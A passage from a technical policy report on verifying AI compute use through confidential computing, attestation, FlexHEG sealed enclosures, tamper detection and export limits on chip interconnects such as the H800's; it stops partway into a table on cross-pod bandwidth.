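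The BMC could also be useful to a regulator, since it already reads power use and most large data centers have one. An industry standard, the Datacenter Secure Control Module (DC-SCM), makes the BMC easier to replace by putting management and security functions on a plug-in module. Petrie and Aarne suggest that such a module could hold their guarantee processor, because replacing the module would hardly affect the chips' speed. Nvidia's NVL72 racks, which contain 72 AI chips, use a slightly smaller module with the same electrical connections as the DC-SCM.

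An inspector would have to replace 2,000 of these modules, one for every eight chips, if the servers in the example run accepted them. An operator could easily take them out again. The module is off the main path between the chips, so Petrie and Aarne expect it to be easier to deceive than a device on that path. It might be able to read the AI chip's memory directly, but confidential mode blocks other devices from doing that.

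### From one chip to a rack

Nvidia brought confidential computing to its AI chips in 2023, with the H100. *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs* (2024) notes that the H100's family, Hopper, was the first GPU family to support it, so the older A100 cannot use it. Owners can turn it on for H100s already in use by updating the firmware and drivers, provided that the server's CPU has the necessary protections.

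At first, a virtual machine could use only one protected chip. In April 2025, Petrie and Aarne described an early-access multi-chip version that worked only within a single server and did not support Nvidia's Grace CPU. The general release added a mode called Protected PCIe for servers with eight H100s or H200s. One virtual machine uses all eight chips and the four switches that connect them, and attestation covers the switches too.

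This mode encrypts only the PCIe connection between the CPU and the AI chips. Traffic between the chips travels over NVLink, Nvidia's scale-up network, which Nvidia left unencrypted for speed. Gu and colleagues point out that someone who tapped those links might read or change the data.

Blackwell chips have circuits that encrypt NVLink traffic at close to full speed, but the software support came later. In a thread on Nvidia's developer forum, *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?*, a user complained that NVLink did not appear in an eight-chip confidential machine. A later reply confirmed that eight B200s worked with the version 590 driver. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) found that only Microsoft and Google offered confidential H100s in regular service, and that no cloud company offered the Blackwell version.

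The Vera Rubin NVL72, which Nvidia announced in January 2026, encrypts traffic across a whole rack of 72 AI chips and 36 CPUs. VentureBeat described it as the first platform to do so at that scale.

| Path or part | H100 | Blackwell | Vera Rubin NVL72 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPU to AI chip | Encrypted | Encrypted | Encrypted |
| AI chip to AI chip over NVLink | Not encrypted | Encrypted for up to 8 chips | Encrypted for 72 chips |
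| AI chip's main memory | Not encrypted, but closed to the host | Encrypted | Protected, according to Nvidia |

The H100's unencrypted memory is less exposed than its NVLink traffic, because the memory sits in the same package as the GPU die. Reading it would mean opening the package.

Sina's *英伟达扩展机密计算服务，新增裸金属部署选项保护AI模型与数据* (2026) reported that on October 21, 2026, Nvidia extended its confidential computing product to dedicated servers in other companies' data centers. This version, called Confidential Bare Metal, lets an AI developer control the whole machine and verify it without trusting the company that hosts it. The host then knows less about its customer's work and would have to rely on measurements from outside the machine, such as power use and chip-hours.

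A large training run still extends far beyond one protected group. The example run's 16,000 H100s would form 2,000 groups of eight. Even with 72 chips per rack, 16,000 chips would need 223 racks. In ordinary clusters, the network card copies data directly to and from the AI chip's memory. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, explain that confidential mode blocks this direct copying, so data for another server has to pass through the CPU memory of both servers.

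Asad and Grunseid measured the encrypted path between the CPU and a B200 chip at about 10 gigabytes per second. The network cards in the example run can carry 50 gigabytes per second for each chip. The example run uses a different chip, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that communication between servers could slow down severely. They did not measure a job across several servers. A newer standard would admit the AI chip and the network card directly into the CPU's protected environment, and Linux gained initial support for parts of it in February 2026.

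### What the protection costs

Within one server, the slowdown from confidential mode depends more on the workload and the software than on the chip. Asad and Grunseid of Confidential.ai ran the same jobs on eight B200s with confidential mode on and off.

| Work | Loss of speed, or extra time for training |
|---|---|
| One chip answering users, adapted software | Under 1% |
| One chip answering users, standard software | 34–39% |
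| Four chips serving a large model | 1.5% |
| Eight chips serving the same model | About 3% |
| Eight chips, answers of only 256 tokens | 14% |
| Eight chips training, two models | 11–13% |
| Eight chips training with 8-bit numbers | 24% |

Nvidia's own tests on the B300, another Blackwell chip, gave a similar picture for well-configured inference, with losses of 1.0 to 7.5 percent.

The chip's arithmetic runs at almost full speed. One delay occurs when the CPU launches a small program on the chip, because the command now travels through an encrypted channel and takes about 12 microseconds longer. In one test, producing the next token for a group of users took about 185 launches, which added 2.3 milliseconds to a step that normally took 4.5. Programmers can avoid most of this delay by recording a sequence of launches and sending it as one command. In a simplified test with 181 launches per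 step, this reduced the slowdown from 141 percent to 4 percent.

Confidential mode also slows the standard software by making the chip finish copying each result to the CPU before it starts the next step. Without confidential mode, the chip does both at once. A change to the software restores this overlap.

The slowdown from encryption between chips is harder to avoid. Encryption slows the exchange of data between chips that share a calculation by about 10 percent, and training involves many such exchanges. If training took 11 to 13 percent longer, a 90-day run would take 100 to 102 days, not counting any delay between servers. Based on Petrie and Aarne's guesses about what developers would tolerate, confidential inference is fast enough for ordinary use, but a rule requiring confidential training would need high-level political backing.

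### When the owner can open the server

When used to enforce rules, the confidential mode is most vulnerable to physical attack. Gu and colleagues cite 2025 research in which people with physical access to a server defeated its CPU's protections. Nertney and Mandakolathur write that Nvidia's product should withstand basic physical attacks, such as a device that taps the CPU's memory or its connection to the AI chip, but that Nvidia does not promise protection against sophisticated ones. Gu and colleagues also exclude sophisticated attacks, and add that probing the inside of a modern chip package would probably destroy it.

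That boundary suits a cloud customer better than a regulator, because a developer with its own data center can open its servers at any time. If the verifier accepts any valid signature, the developer could use one stolen CPU key to forge reports for 2,000 servers. If the verifier requires reports from 2,000 different known machines, the developer has to extract 2,000 keys, which restores the cost per machine that makes laboratory attacks unattractive.

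Petrie and Aarne think this level of security may be enough for domestic regulation, where a company would struggle to hide a large effort to break it. Between countries, they would use it as a stopgap, together with tamper-evident hardware, extra sensors and intelligence agencies looking for attempts to cheat. Ansari argues for a similar standard and compares it with inspections of nuclear material, which rely on detecting tampering and don't assume it is impossible.

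### Chains and cross-checks

An attestation is a chain, because the verdict is wrong if any part of it fails. Take three links: the CPU's protection, the AI chip's firmware and Nvidia's list of expected values. If each has a 95 percent chance of being sound, and they fail independently, all three are sound with a probability of

0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 ≈ 86 percent.

A real attestation has more links than this, including the fused key, the certificates and the verifier. If ten links each had an independent 95 percent chance of holding, the whole chain would have about a 60 percent chance.

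Separate checks on the same rule combine in the opposite way, because a violation goes undetected only if all of them miss it. Suppose a developer runs a forbidden training job, and an inspector looks at attested software logs, the site's power meter and traffic records from the network cards. If each check independently catches half of all violations, all three miss 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 12.5 percent. Together they catch 87.5 percent, more than the chain of three much stronger links.

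The two rules can be combined. If an intact chain always catches the violation, a chain of three links catches 86 percent of violations. Adding the power meter, which catches half of those the chain misses, raises this to 93 percent. A fourth link at 95 percent would lower the chain's own rate to 81 percent. So adding a mediocre independent check can help more than carefully improving one link.

But the sum for cross-checks assumes that they fail for unrelated reasons, and a shared key breaks that assumption. Suppose all three checks depend on one signing key, and the violator has a 20 percent chance of having stolen it. With the key, the violator fools all three. If each check still catches half of violations overall, it must catch 62.5 percent when the key is safe. The three together then catch

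0.8 × (1 − 0.375³) ≈ 76 percent,

and no number of further checks with the same key could bring the total above 80 percent. A shared supplier can have the same effect, because one design flaw, dishonest employee or government order could compromise every check at once.

Sharing a supplier does less harm in a chain, where every link must hold. If the three links always failed together, the chain would be sound 95 percent of the time, compared with 86 percent if they failed independently. A single supplier is therefore a sensible choice for the parts of one attestation but a poor choice for the checks on it.

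Nvidia signs the AI chip's firmware, issues the chip's certificates and publishes the expected values. Fleet Intelligence's daily check relies on the same kind of evidence and the same Nvidia service, so it repeats the attestation rather than independently confirming it. In an H100 server, the CPU's report comes from Intel or AMD, but in a Vera Rubin rack, Nvidia designs the CPUs as well. An inspector who doubts Nvidia, or the government that can give it orders, needs evidence from another source, such as a power meter that the inspector installed.

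Petrie and Aarne apply the same reasoning inside a device. They suggest buying three guarantee processors from different manufacturers, running the same instructions on all of them and acting on any result that at least two of them produce. If each works correctly 95 percent of the time, at least two do so 99.3 percent of the time. But if all three contain the same faulty circuit, voting is no more reliable than using one processor. They also warn that using more suppliers may create more chances for sabotage.

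### What attestation cannot stop

Even a perfect attestation covers only what the machine measured. The CPU's report contains a fingerprint of the software at launch, so it doesn't cover code that a program loads later. Two companies, EQTY Lab and Mithril Security, are working on ways to extend the record to a whole training run. In EQTY's method, as Petrie and Aarne describe it, the CPU's and the AI chip's keys sign a record of the starting software and of a temporary key. The temporary key signs all the data and code that the machine loads after that. An auditor who receives the full logs can check them against the signatures.

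This would help with the driver's log of the programs it sends to the chip. If the driver is part of the attested software, a replacement driver that left out log entries would have a different fingerprint, and the verifier would detect the change.

However, confidential mode removes another source of evidence. Nertney and Mandakolathur explain that it turns off the chip's performance counters because they could reveal a customer's work. A development mode keeps both the counters and the encryption on. A regulator who wanted both full protection and the chip's own count of operations would need a change from Nvidia.

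Nvidia's confidential computing does not force a developer to attest, or prevent it from running other software on the same chips. An H100 works normally with confidential mode off, and the owner can change the setting and restart the chip. A developer could attest 8,000 chips running a permitted job while training a forbidden model on another 8,000. The reports from the first group would be accurate, and an inspector would need a list of all 16,000 chips to know that half had not attested.

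Attestation can become a condition of access if someone else holds something the operator needs. Model owners already use it this way, sending out an encrypted model and having a key server release the decryption key only after the machine passes attestation, as Nvidia describes. This protects a finished model from copying by the company that hosts it. It does not constrain a developer that trains its own model, because the developer already has the data, the code and the keys. To withhold something from that developer, a regulator would need control over the chip itself. Licensing firmware would provide that control, and Petrie and Aarne suggest making each new licence depend on attested records.

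## Sealed enclosures: the FlexHEG proposal

Nvidia's confidential computing has two weaknesses as a way to enforce rules. The owner can open the server, and everyone else has to trust firmware that Nvidia controls. The flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (FlexHEG) proposal would address both. A small processor with a published design would check what an AI chip does, and a sealed enclosure around the two would detect any attempt to break in.

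Petrie and Aarne would also use the small processor, called the guarantee processor, to count operations across a cluster. Suppose a rule forbids training runs above 10²⁵ FLOP without a licence. The guarantee processor could block the step that would cross the limit. It could also let everything run and sign a statement that the finished model took less than 10²⁵ FLOP, without revealing the exact total. A government could use such statements to prove to a rival that it complies without showing how it trains its models.

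### From a memo to a three-part report

David Dalrymple, a researcher known as davidad, came up with the idea. His talk *flexHEG* presents it as a way to secure hardware without enabling covert surveillance. The August 2024 memo *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* requires that nobody have a workable way around the check, even by sophisticated tampering, without permanently disabling the device. It also requires that decision-makers be able to change the rules without changing the hardware.

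The memo divided the system into a secure processor, the information it needs to judge a calculation, a tamper detector that can disable the device, and a power source that works when the device is unplugged. It rated the maturity of the individual technologies between 2 and 6 on a nine-step scale, where 2 is little more than a concept and 6 is a demonstration in realistic conditions. The goal was to have convincing prototypes by the end of 2025. In the second half of 2024, Jaan Tallinn, Blake Borgeson and the Future of Life Institute offered money for feasibility research through a grant round described in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEGs)* (2024).

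The three-part report of April 2025, which the British research agency ARIA commissioned, was less ambitious than Dalrymple's original vision. In that vision, chips would enforce rules that governments had agreed on, and nobody would need to know where the chips were or who owned them. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, the first part, argues that this is probably not feasible for early versions. Nobody could justifiably trust the seals and software to be flawless before the technology had seen wide use, so inspectors would have to visit occasionally and would need a list of owners and locations. The report also treats automatic enforcement as optional and gives equal attention to devices that only produce evidence.

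Prototypes so far cover parts of the design. Petrie and Aarne mention one that measures a chip's power use in fine detail. A company called TamperSec is developing enclosures for AI hardware, according to a job advertisement that jonathan h posted on the forum LessWrong. But in April 2026 Ansari placed FlexHEG among the mechanisms that need research and development, a category for plausible ideas without working prototypes. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) also lists a related device, a tamper-proof module to protect AI models from theft, as something to design and build. The module ranked eighth in importance among the priorities collected from industry, government and civil society.

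### Checking a chip's work

A guarantee processor can be much smaller than the chip it monitors. Petrie and Aarne would like it to be able to recheck the work of one of the 192 streaming multiprocessors (groups of cores) in a Blackwell chip, about half a percent of the chip's capacity.

In the proposal's most ambitious scheme, the developer's software declares each operation as the chip performs it, for example that the chip multiplied two blocks of numbers and stored the result in a certain place. The guarantee processor recomputes a random sample of operations and compares its results with the declared ones. If it rechecks one operation in 192, and a check always exposes a false declaration, a developer who makes 1,000 false declarations has a (191/192)¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.5 percent, chance of escaping notice. At ten operations per second, a chip would perform 1,000 operations in 100 seconds.

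The guarantee processor could use the verified declarations to determine how many operations went into a model or whether the chip was training, but not the purpose of the computation. A model that searches software for security holes does the same calculations whether its user wants to repair the holes or exploit them.

This can reassure a foreign government only if outsiders can inspect the guarantee processor. Petrie and Aarne propose publishing its design so that auditors could scan randomly chosen finished processors and compare the scans with the design. Existing open designs such as OpenTitan offer a starting point. A full AI chip would be much harder to inspect this way because it is far more complex and its design is a trade secret.

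### Five places for the processor

| Place | What the processor could see | Can it be retrofitted? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI chip's die | Everything on the chip | Yes, through firmware for processors already there; a new circuit needs a new chip | Outsiders would struggle to audit it |
| Memory stacks | The model and data in memory | No | Current stacks have little or no programmable logic |
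| Network card | Traffic between servers, and possibly the chip's memory | Yes, by replacing the card | Misses traffic that stays inside a server or rack |
| Control module | Power readings, and possibly the chip's memory | Yes, easily | Sits off the main data path, so its readings are easier to fake |
| Plug-in card | Possibly the chip's memory | Yes, if a slot is free | Its readings pass through parts that an attacker could alter |

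Nvidia's chips reportedly already contain 10 to 40 small general-purpose cores, some of which run the GPU System Processor and have access to the memory controllers. Firmware on these cores would be the quickest way to put the check on the die, though Nvidia would have to sign it. All the leading AI chips use memory stacks, so one design built into the stacks could suit several brands. The memory makers Samsung and SK Hynix are trying to add processors to their stacks to speed up calculations, and a guarantee processor might share that space.

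Petrie and Aarne consider the network card the most promising option for an outside team. Data-center operators can already replace it, as Amazon is doing in its versions of Nvidia's 72-chip racks. Amazon's Nitro system also uses a network card to enforce security boundaries between customers. But the change would be costly for an operator with custom cards. Like the control module, a plug-in card would hardly affect a training run's speed.

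### The interlock

A device that only measures a chip is only reliable if the measurements are genuine. Petrie and Aarne therefore propose an interlock, a component that all data and instructions must pass through to enter or leave the accelerator. The guarantee processor can then read and stop this traffic. The interlock can also encrypt data leaving the enclosure so that only approved devices can use it.

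The chip can remain a black box, which makes the design easier to adapt to other brands. But the interlock has to match the chip's speed and might need replacing with each new generation. A simpler interlock would read data from a buffer and leave the encryption to other hardware.

A network card alone would not make a complete interlock, because the NVLink traffic between chips and the instructions from the server's CPU don't pass through it. Servers may also have separate connections for storage and remote management. The enclosure would have to contain the chips, the CPU and the NVLink connections, and a guarantee processor would have to control every cable that leaves. In a 72-chip rack, where NVLink joins all the chips, that means enclosing the whole rack or putting an interlock on each NVLink connection as well.

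Petrie and Aarne's overhead estimate includes encryption, which they assume takes 75 simple operations per byte. They compare the total with the H100's 1.98 × 10¹⁵ operations per second on 8-bit numbers. The table's last column compares the results with their three levels of acceptable overhead: 1 to 2, 5 and 20 percent. The network card's share below uses the same method.

| Traffic that the interlock encrypts | Gigabytes per second per H100 | Share of the chip's computing power | Cost level it would fit |
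|---|---|---|---|
| Network card, as in the example run | 50 | 0.2% | Ordinary |
| CPU connection | 128 | 0.5% | Ordinary |
| NVLink | 900 | 3% | Regulation |
| Memory | 3,000 | 11% | High-level backing |

The estimate could be too high, because dedicated encryption circuits like Blackwell's would use much less power than the chip's own arithmetic. It could also be too low, because it leaves out delays, such as the 10 percent that Asad and Grunseid measured for exchanges between Blackwell chips. Checking rules would add overhead too, and Ansari points out that no published work has addressed how much passing all of a chip's traffic through a guarantee processor would slow the chip. The table therefore shows only that the overhead of encryption by itself need not be prohibitive.

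### Sealing a chip, a tray or a rack

The seal could go around a single chip, a tray of chips, a whole rack or, in the extreme case, a data center. In Nvidia's 72-chip rack, each tray holds four chips.

| | One chip | Tray of four | Rack of 72 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heat removal | Through a very thin seal, or with the cooler sealed inside | Air or liquid crosses the boundary | The same, for at least 86 kilowatts |
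| Repair | Replace one sealed unit | One fault can affect four chips | Almost certain to be needed within a few years |
| Attack surface | Small, and each break exposes one chip | Larger, and each break exposes four | Largest, and each break exposes 72 |
| Traffic that needs encryption | Everything leaving the chip, including NVLink | NVLink between trays, and the network | The network between racks |

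Heat is the hardest problem for the chip-sized version, because a B200 gives off up to 1,200 watts. A seal between the chip and its cooler has to be extremely thin and conduct heat well. Sealing the cooler inside with the chip avoids this, but then air or liquid has to pass through the enclosure's wall. Petrie and Aarne suggest blowing air through a metal-coated foam with no straight path through it, while radio sensors detect changes in the foam's shape. For liquid cooling, a closed loop inside the enclosure could pass its heat to a second loop outside.

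Large enclosures are quicker to design because they don't have to fit one particular chip, and makers of standard racks could reuse the same outer dimensions. They also reduce the need for encryption. Their main drawback is repair. If 1 percent of chips a year develop a fault repairable only by opening the enclosure, a rack of 72 has a 52 percent chance of at least one such fault in its first year and a 3 percent chance of lasting five years without one.

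Manufacturers could include spare chips. If eight of a rack's 72 chips were spares, about 99 percent of racks would still have enough working chips after five years. But the spares would be 11 percent of the total, more than the 5 percent that Petrie and Aarne think developers might accept under regulation. Spare chips don't help when other parts fail, and they help less in Google's clusters, where the chips form a grid and one dead chip disrupts the routes between others. The alternative is supervised repair, with an inspector present whenever someone opens the rack.

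These boundaries can be nested. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), which aims to protect AI models, calls for shielded racks as well as chips that decrypt data only internally. The shielding is meant to contain stray signals, so it would not replace a tamper detector. At the largest scale, *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) proposes fingerprinting the data that enters and leaves a whole cluster. Inspectors could then check the operator's account of its work against the fingerprints, but they would need other methods to find machines outside the cluster.

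### Detecting a break-in

A conductive mesh embedded in the wall of the enclosure can detect a break-in. A fine wire winds back and forth across the surface, and a circuit measures its electrical resistance or capacitance, which changes if someone drills through the wall or peels it back. A radio signal inside the enclosure can also reveal a break-in, because a foreign object changes how the waves travel, but the prototype that Petrie and Aarne cite had been tested only with metal probes. Other sensors can detect lasers, radiation and unusual voltages or temperatures.

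Active sensors need power even in a shipping crate, usually from a battery. The 2024 memo also considered a design in which losing power would destroy the chip. That would prevent an attacker from disabling the sensors by letting the battery run down, but an honest owner who left a device in storage too long would lose the chip.

A physically unclonable function (PUF) needs no battery. It turns tiny, uncontrolled variations in a physical object, which could be the mesh itself, into a secret key. The device measures the mesh whenever it needs the key and never stores the key permanently. If someone cuts the mesh, the measurements change and the device can no longer reproduce the key, so it cannot sign attestations or decrypt its data.

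A PUF may take seconds to produce its key, and an attack might succeed in a fraction of that time, so Petrie and Aarne would combine a PUF with active sensors. An attacker might also read the key when the device uses it, because it then has to pass through ordinary circuits. Losing the key would disable the chip only if the key protected something the chip can't work without, such as its firmware. Someone who obtained one unencrypted copy of that firmware, perhaps from an employee of the manufacturer, could use it on every chip they had opened.

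*GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (Tee and Happel, 2026) tests a related idea on AI chips themselves. Its method recognizes individual chips without relying only on a stored key, and it identified them with up to 100 percent accuracy in small tests. This would help an inspector notice that someone had moved a key to another chip, even if the enclosure had failed.

### Evidence or disablement

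When the sensors detect a break-in, the device can leave evidence for an inspector, erase its keys, or destroy the chip. Evidence is enough for a rule about past use. But if the chips must keep obeying a rule after their owner renounces it, the device has to stop working before anyone can remove the guarantee processor.

Evidence of tampering is easier to provide. Petrie and Aarne estimate that adapting existing seals and cameras to AI data centers would take 2 to 10 person-years of work and could produce usable results in 1 to 3 years. Researchers have defeated some seals used in nuclear monitoring, but a cheating developer would need to defeat seals many times. If a developer has opened 100 of its 2,000 servers and inspectors examine 50 at random, they have about a 93 percent chance of finding at least one opened server, assuming they recognize every one they examine.

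Petrie and Aarne describe disabling a chip with charged capacitors that send a damaging voltage into it. A manufacturer could add these without changing the die. Spreading thousands or millions of one-time switches, called antifuses, through the die is another option, but it would need a new chip. Using heat from a reactive material is more experimental. *Thwarting Key Extraction and Supply Chain attacks by Detonating GPUs* (BSides Las Vegas, 2025) describes tests on an Nvidia P100 which showed that physical destruction can work, though some attempts failed and the method would need permits and safe containment.

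False alarms make disabling chips expensive. If each device had one false alarm every ten years, the owner would lose a tenth of its chips each year. To limit the loss to 1 percent of the chips' value per year, each device could have no more than one false alarm per century. If a whole rack shared one alarm, a single false alarm would destroy 72 chips worth about $2.2 million. Erasing the keys is a milder response, because the chip could still calculate and might return to the factory for new ones. But an openly hostile owner could simply keep using the chip without its keys.

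FlexHEG's designers would also keep the tamper detector completely separate from the guarantee processor, so that nobody could use the destruction as a remote kill switch. The guarantee processor could still stop a chip if its rules required a licence.

### What certified modules show

Banks and governments have used sealed security modules for decades to protect cryptographic keys. The highest level of FIPS 140, a US government standard for such modules, is level 4, which requires them to detect physical intrusion and erase their secrets. Petrie and Aarne counted four devices at this level on sale in April 2025, from IBM and Private Machines. Nobody had publicly broken any of them, although researchers had extracted keys from an older IBM module.

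Some of these modules are whole servers. HashiCorp's vendor listing for *Private Machines* describes the company's ENFORCER SRX1 as the first cloud-ready server with level 4 certification under FIPS 140-2. So manufacturers can seal a whole server, with its cooling, and pass a demanding test. Sealing chips that each produce 1,200 watts of heat, packed 72 to a rack, is much harder, and module makers publish little about how their seals work.

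The certificate also covers a different task from FlexHEG's. A security module succeeds if it erases its keys before a thief can read them, even if the processor still works afterwards, whereas an enforcement device has to make the processor useless. Buyers of security modules also usually want the seal to hold, so they guard the device. A FlexHEG buyer may be the attacker, and may own thousands of identical devices to practice on.

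### How the rules change

A guarantee processor needs updates to stay current, but it would be useless if it accepted any update. Petrie and Aarne propose that the device keep a list of authorized signers and install an update only after counting valid signatures from a minimum number of different signers. That minimum can depend on the change, so replacing the whole system might take a large majority, while adjusting a threshold within a fixed range might take a smaller one. An update can also change the list of signers, so a majority that gained control could keep it.

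The signer could be the chip's owner alone. The device would then enforce nothing against the owner's wishes, but it could still produce evidence for others. An owner could also commit to a rule for a fixed period, giving up the power to remove it until the period ends. Two rival states could each do this on condition that the other did the same. The signer could also be a national regulator or a group of governments.

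Binding unwilling owners to rules also requires a way to make them install updates. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* gives the example of a device that stops if it has not been updated for three months. Petrie and Aarne would enforce updates through operating licences that name the oldest version still allowed. With a three-month interval, though, an owner could start and finish the 90-day run on 16,000 H100s before having to install a new limit. Shorter intervals would give owners more work and expose them more to delays in signing.

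Forced updates also give the signers more power. If the old rules stay in force until enough governments approve new ones, a group that refuses to sign can only block the change. If the old rules expire, the same group can stop every chip, as with jointly signed licences. To prevent this, the chips could fall back on a baseline ruleset that always permits certain work, such as small clusters or approved models. But nobody could force owners to accept a correction to the baseline, so any loophole in it would remain open. A baseline that allowed very little would give owners hardly any protection against a shutdown.

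### Objections and replies

Ansari points out that FlexHEG concentrates enforcement in one guarantee processor, which is easier to shield than thousands of off-switches across a die but creates a single point of failure. Petrie and Aarne suggest partial remedies. Several processors from different makers could vote, many sensors could trigger the tamper response independently, and a seal around the chip could sit inside a larger one. These measures make a single device harder to attack but offer less protection against a mistake in the published rule-checking code, which every device would share. Unlike an off-switch in silicon, that code can be corrected, but a hostile owner could exploit the flaw until the next compulsory update.

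States are a bigger concern. Petrie and Aarne themselves think that national attackers can probably defeat the best current enclosures, and that the cost per device, which matters most, is hard to estimate. States might also help design the devices, as they would have to under a treaty, and could suggest a seal with a hidden weakness, for example to one kind of laser. The proposed remedies are inspections, intelligence work and dismantling randomly chosen devices. FlexHEG looks achievable by Ansari's standard, which requires detectable tampering rather than a perfect seal, but it no longer meets the memo's first condition.

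Another objection is that the technology may take too long to develop. Petrie and Aarne outline a development program costing $10 million to $100 million. Their estimates for its main parts add up to roughly 40 to 90 person-years, excluding the work of combining them. If the result fitted existing servers easily, deployment could follow in 2 to 4 years. Otherwise it would have to wait for new chips. Their 2027 target now looks out of reach, since nobody has publicly shown a complete prototype. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* accepts that the technology may come too late or prove unnecessary, but argues that partial versions would still help to protect AI models and support domestic rules.

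The same report concedes that a worldwide system for controlling computing could be badly abused. As safeguards, it proposes requiring several major states to approve any rule, or limiting the devices to producing evidence. Neither safeguard could bind a powerful state forever, because a country with its own chip factories could go back to making chips without the enclosure. In a simple model the report mentions, staying in the agreement is rational if a state that cheated would have at most a 75 percent chance of winning the race, uncoordinated development carries at least a 10 percent risk of catastrophe, and winning is worth no more than about 1.5 times the existing balance of power. Governments would disagree about all three numbers.

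FlexHEG would need manufacturers' cooperation to have any effect. *The Open-Weight Paradox* considers adoption a bigger obstacle than engineering because it depends on so few companies. It suggests that companies might accept one international standard to avoid a patchwork of national ones, or in return for access to restricted markets. China's reaction to the H20 shows how uncertain the incentive of market access is. FlexHEG's published design and shared control are meant to overcome such distrust, but a foreign buyer would also have to believe that the installed device matches the published design.

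## Limits on the links between chips: the H800 and the fixed-set proposal

Nvidia has already sold chips with deliberately slowed links, though nobody has publicly shown a sealed rack of AI chips. The H800, an export version of the H100, could move 400 gigabytes per second (GB/s) over NVLink, compared with 900 for the H100. According to *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025), Nvidia also lowered the H800's speed on 64-bit numbers, which matter more in scientific simulation than in AI.

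Nvidia was responding to a US export rule of October 2022, which covered only chips that were fast at both arithmetic and data transfer. The rule scored arithmetic by multiplying a chip's trillions of operations per second by the number of bits in each number, and set the threshold at 4,800. An H100 scores 989 × 16, or about 15,800. The data-transfer threshold was 600 GB/s over all of a chip's connections except those to memory, according to *Summary of ECCN Changes* (2022), a guide to the rule by the law firm ArentFox. The H800's 400 GB/s of NVLink traffic and 128 GB/s to the CPU add up to 528 GB/s, so Nvidia could sell it to China without a licence, although its AI arithmetic was as fast as the H100's.

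The rule also covered chips that someone could program to reach 600 GB/s, so a speed limit in a replaceable driver, like the one on cryptocurrency mining, would not have been enough to exempt a chip.

This gap lasted about a year. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), the revised rule from the US agency in charge of export controls, set thresholds based on arithmetic alone. From November 17, 2023, it covered any chip with a score of 4,800, and data-center chips with a score of 1,600 if they packed enough arithmetic into each square millimeter. The H800 was far over the first threshold. (One of the agency's replies to commenters states that it kept the link-speed test, but the new thresholds don't contain one.)

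*Where the Chips Fall*, a history of the controls by the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that the old test had proved too easy to game. An official quoted by Export Compliance Daily said the density threshold was meant to stop companies from stringing small chips together to match a restricted one. Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, reversed the H800's compromise by keeping the full 900 GB/s of NVLink but only about 15 percent of the H100's arithmetic speed.

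### How DeepSeek worked within the limit

DeepSeek trained its V3 model on H800s. *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025) reports that training took 2.788 million chip-hours for 14.8 trillion tokens. At the 35 percent utilization of the example run, training would have used about 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about a third of the EU's threshold.

V3 is a mixture-of-experts model. Most of its layers contain 256 specialized blocks, called experts, and each token uses eight of them plus one that all tokens share. DeepSeek spread the experts over 64 chips in eight servers, so the chips had to keep sending tokens to one another. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) puts the time for this traffic at about the same as the time for the calculation itself. The engineers reduced the delay in several ways:

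- They avoided splitting individual matrices across chips, a common technique that needs constant NVLink traffic.
- They let each token use experts on at most four of the eight servers. A token crosses the slower network once per server, and NVLink then passes it to the right chips inside.
- They sent tokens to the experts as 8-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones, which halved that part of the traffic.
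- They processed two batches at once, so that a chip could calculate on one while the other's data was traveling.

Each server also had eight network cards, one per chip, each able to send 50 GB/s. NVLink on the H800 can send 200 GB/s in one direction, or about 160 in practice, so it was only about three to four times as fast as the network.

For these methods, DeepSeek set aside 20 of each chip's 132 groups of cores, or 15 percent, to handle communication. An H100 would have needed some cores for communication too, so the export limit accounts for only part of that share. The limit also required a great deal of engineering and constrained the model's design, since tokens couldn't choose freely among all 256 experts. Still, a capable company was able to train a leading model under the limit without tampering with any chips.

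### A fast pod with a slow exit

In the document that ended the H800's exemption, the Bureau of Industry and Security also asked for comments on a much tighter limit. A manufacturer would sell a set of chips that could communicate at full speed with one another, but at no more than 1 GB/s with anything outside the set. The agency's example was a set of up to 256 AI chips with their CPUs and network cards. Such a product might be exempt from the export controls, because buyers could use it for small and medium training runs but not for the largest ones. The agency asked for designs that would be hard to circumvent, and for estimates of cost and demand.

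In 2024, Gabriel Kulp and colleagues at the research organization RAND developed the idea under the name "fixed set". Such a set is also called a pod. O'Gara and colleagues describe a looser version without predefined pods, which puts an adjustable cap on the number of connected chips or on their total link speed. The aim, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, is to make a large training run take perhaps 100 times as long as it would on the same chips with fast links. A data center could also point to its slow links as evidence that it isn't doing a large training run.

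The agency's wording would allow a limit on traffic in only one direction. That could work, because pods that train a model together must both send and receive updates. A pod that received quickly but sent slowly could still load its training data at full speed.

The amount of training a single pod can do by itself depends on its chips. At 35 percent utilization, 256 H100s produce about 6.9 × 10²³ FLOP in 90 days, one fifteenth of the EU's threshold. They would need about 15 months to supply the chip-hours that DeepSeek used for V3. Newer chips are more than twice as fast, so a pod of 256 would finish in well under a year. If the number of chips per pod is fixed at the factory, each new generation allows larger training runs. Regulators could compensate by lowering the cap if it were adjustable.

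### What 1 GB/s would slow down

The usual way to train across pods is to give each pod a full copy of the model and different training data. In each step, every pod computes a list of suggested changes to the model's parameters, called gradients. The pods then average their gradients and update their copies before starting the next step.

A model with 70 billion parameters has 140 GB of gradients at two bytes per parameter. If each of the pod's 256 chips can send 1 GB/s out of the pod, together they can send the gradients in 140 ÷ 256, or about 0.55 seconds. If the whole pod can send only 1 GB/s, this takes 140 seconds. The agency's example limits the product or set, which implies that the limit covers the whole pod, but a rule that left this unclear could be 256 times weaker than intended.

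Suppose a training step takes five seconds without the delay, which is enough time for 256 H100s to process about a million tokens.

| | 1 GB/s for each chip | 1 GB/s for the whole pod |
|---|---|---|
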